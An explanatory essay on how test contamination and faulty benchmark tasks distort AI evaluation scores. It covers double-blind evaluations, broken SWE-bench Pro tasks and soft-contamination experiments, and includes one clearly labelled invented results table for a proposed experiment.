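A private test also has to stay private when evaluators use it on a company's model. Normally, either the evaluator sends the questions to the company or the company hands over the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial in which a Gemini Flash Lite model took confidential tests inside an encrypted environment. Google couldn't see the questions, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's parameters. This stops the evaluation from leaking the test, but it can't show that the questions were new to the model. If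 an evaluator adapted them from a textbook, the model may have already read that textbook.

Whichever kind of test an evaluator uses, a model with web access can also come across answers during the test.

### A cleaner test can still be a bad one

A test can have faulty questions even if the model has not seen the answers. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

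An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running the tests and studying how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. Five software engineers also reviewed each task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the total), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests required details that the description didn't mention, and some descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests accepted incomplete solutions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

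These flaws make a high score harder to interpret. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70%. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have passed them because the tests were lenient, or because it guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

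### Why a new question may not be a clean one

Even on a sound, unpublished question, a model can do better if it has seen other questions from the same test. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "soft contamination" for reworded test items in training data. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. The table shows its accuracy, with one kind of rewording for each benchmark.

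| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: other half | Reworded: trained half | Reworded: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |

Training a model on reworded copies of half the MuSR problems improved its performance just as much on the other half. The model didn't improve on True Detective, a different set of mystery problems, so it seems to have learned something specific to MuSR. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation.

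Results on the other benchmarks were less clear. Training on reworded copies barely improved accuracy on ZebraLogic, and training on the most heavily altered copies lowered it to about 28% on both halves. The 7-point gain on the other half of MBPP is small compared with the margin of error. Training on reworded MBPP exercises also raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like a general improvement in programming. The training examples included solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, so some of the gains may come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning.

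A second experiment used a smaller share of test material. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples. For the contaminated versions, they replaced 500 of those examples with four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR problems. The next table shows how much better the contaminated versions did than the clean ones.

| Model | Problems with copies in training | Other MuSR problems |
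|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +16.9 points | +11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.2 points | +9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +15.3 points | +11.4 points |

Exact copies gave Olmo 3 almost no advantage on the other problems (51.2% compared with 51.0%), so reworded copies may generalize better. But for Qwen3.5, exact copies worked about as well as reworded ones.

The share of copies was realistic for only some tests. The researchers based it on MBPP, for which about 4 in 10,000 training examples had the same meaning as a given exercise. Short Python exercises are common online, but the researchers found no copies of MuSR problems in Olmo 3's training data. A test with unusual questions may therefore be affected much less by soft contamination than these results suggest.

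A model could have practised on hundreds of problems about cloth without having seen a matched variant of the robe question. That practice helps someone who needs the model to solve school arithmetic problems, but anyone who treats the score as a sign of general reasoning ability will expect too much of the model.

### An experiment with three versions of a model

A single experiment could measure how exposure changes a model's score, confidence, difficulty ratings and explanations, and how much a repair reverses those changes. It would need unpublished questions with known results from pupils. An exam board that tries out its questions before using them could supply 1,000, which researchers would divide at random into two sets of 500. They would write a matched variant of each question in the first set and try out the variants on pupils to check that they were as hard as the originals.

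The researchers would then train several versions of an open model whose training data they could search. The exposed version would train on the first 500 questions with their answers. The unexposed version would get the same amount of training on other questions of the same kind. Its data could not contain any copies of the test, since even one can leave a trace. The repaired version would be the exposed one after either unlearning, a correction to its outputs, or an instruction to ignore what it had learned from the test.

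Each version would answer the 500 seen questions, the 500 unseen ones and the matched variants. Asking each question many times would show how likely the model was to give each answer. The model would state its confidence after answering. In a separate conversation, without being shown the answer, it would estimate what share of pupils would get the question wrong.

Explanations are the hardest to measure. The researchers could ask the model to answer without writing any reasoning, as in the Zero-CoT Probe, and count how often it was right. They could also change a number halfway through its written reasoning and check whether the final answer changed. If the exposed model kept its original answer more often than the unexposed one, its written reasoning would have less influence on the answer.

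The results below are invented to show what such an experiment might find. Questions labeled "seen" were in the training data of the exposed version only, so the unexposed version has not seen any of the questions.

| Version | Questions | Right | Stated confidence | Pupils expected to get it wrong | Right without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | Seen | 60% | 65% | 30% | 35% |
| Unexposed | Unseen | 60% | 65% | 30% | 35% |
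| Unexposed | Variants | 60% | 65% | 30% | 35% |
| Exposed | Seen | 98% | 97% | 10% | 95% |
| Exposed | Unseen | 60% | 67% | 30% | 35% |
| Exposed | Variants | 66% | 85% | 24% | 40% |
| Repaired | Seen | 60% | 92% | 12% | 88% |
| Repaired | Unseen | 54% | 65% | 30% | 31% |
| Repaired | Variants | 50% | 80% | 25% | 29% |

This repair looks perfect only on the score for seen questions, which it brings from 98% back to 60%. The other columns show that the model is still far too confident and still underestimates how hard the questions are for pupils. It also gets 88% right when it has to answer immediately, so it still has the answers stored. Its lower scores on the unseen questions and variants show that the repair has damaged its arithmetic.

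Differences between the versions could still cancel out in the averages, so the researchers would also compare the versions question by question. With 500 questions they could detect fairly small effects. If the differences in stated confidence between two versions had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference would have a standard error of 20/√500, or about 0.9 points. They would also need to train each version several times to allow for variation between training runs.

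Applying the repair to the unexposed version as well would show which changes come from the repair itself rather than from removing the memory. Adding a version with no practice on similar questions would also show how much that practice contributes. Spiesberger and colleagues ran part of this design on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters but recorded only accuracy.
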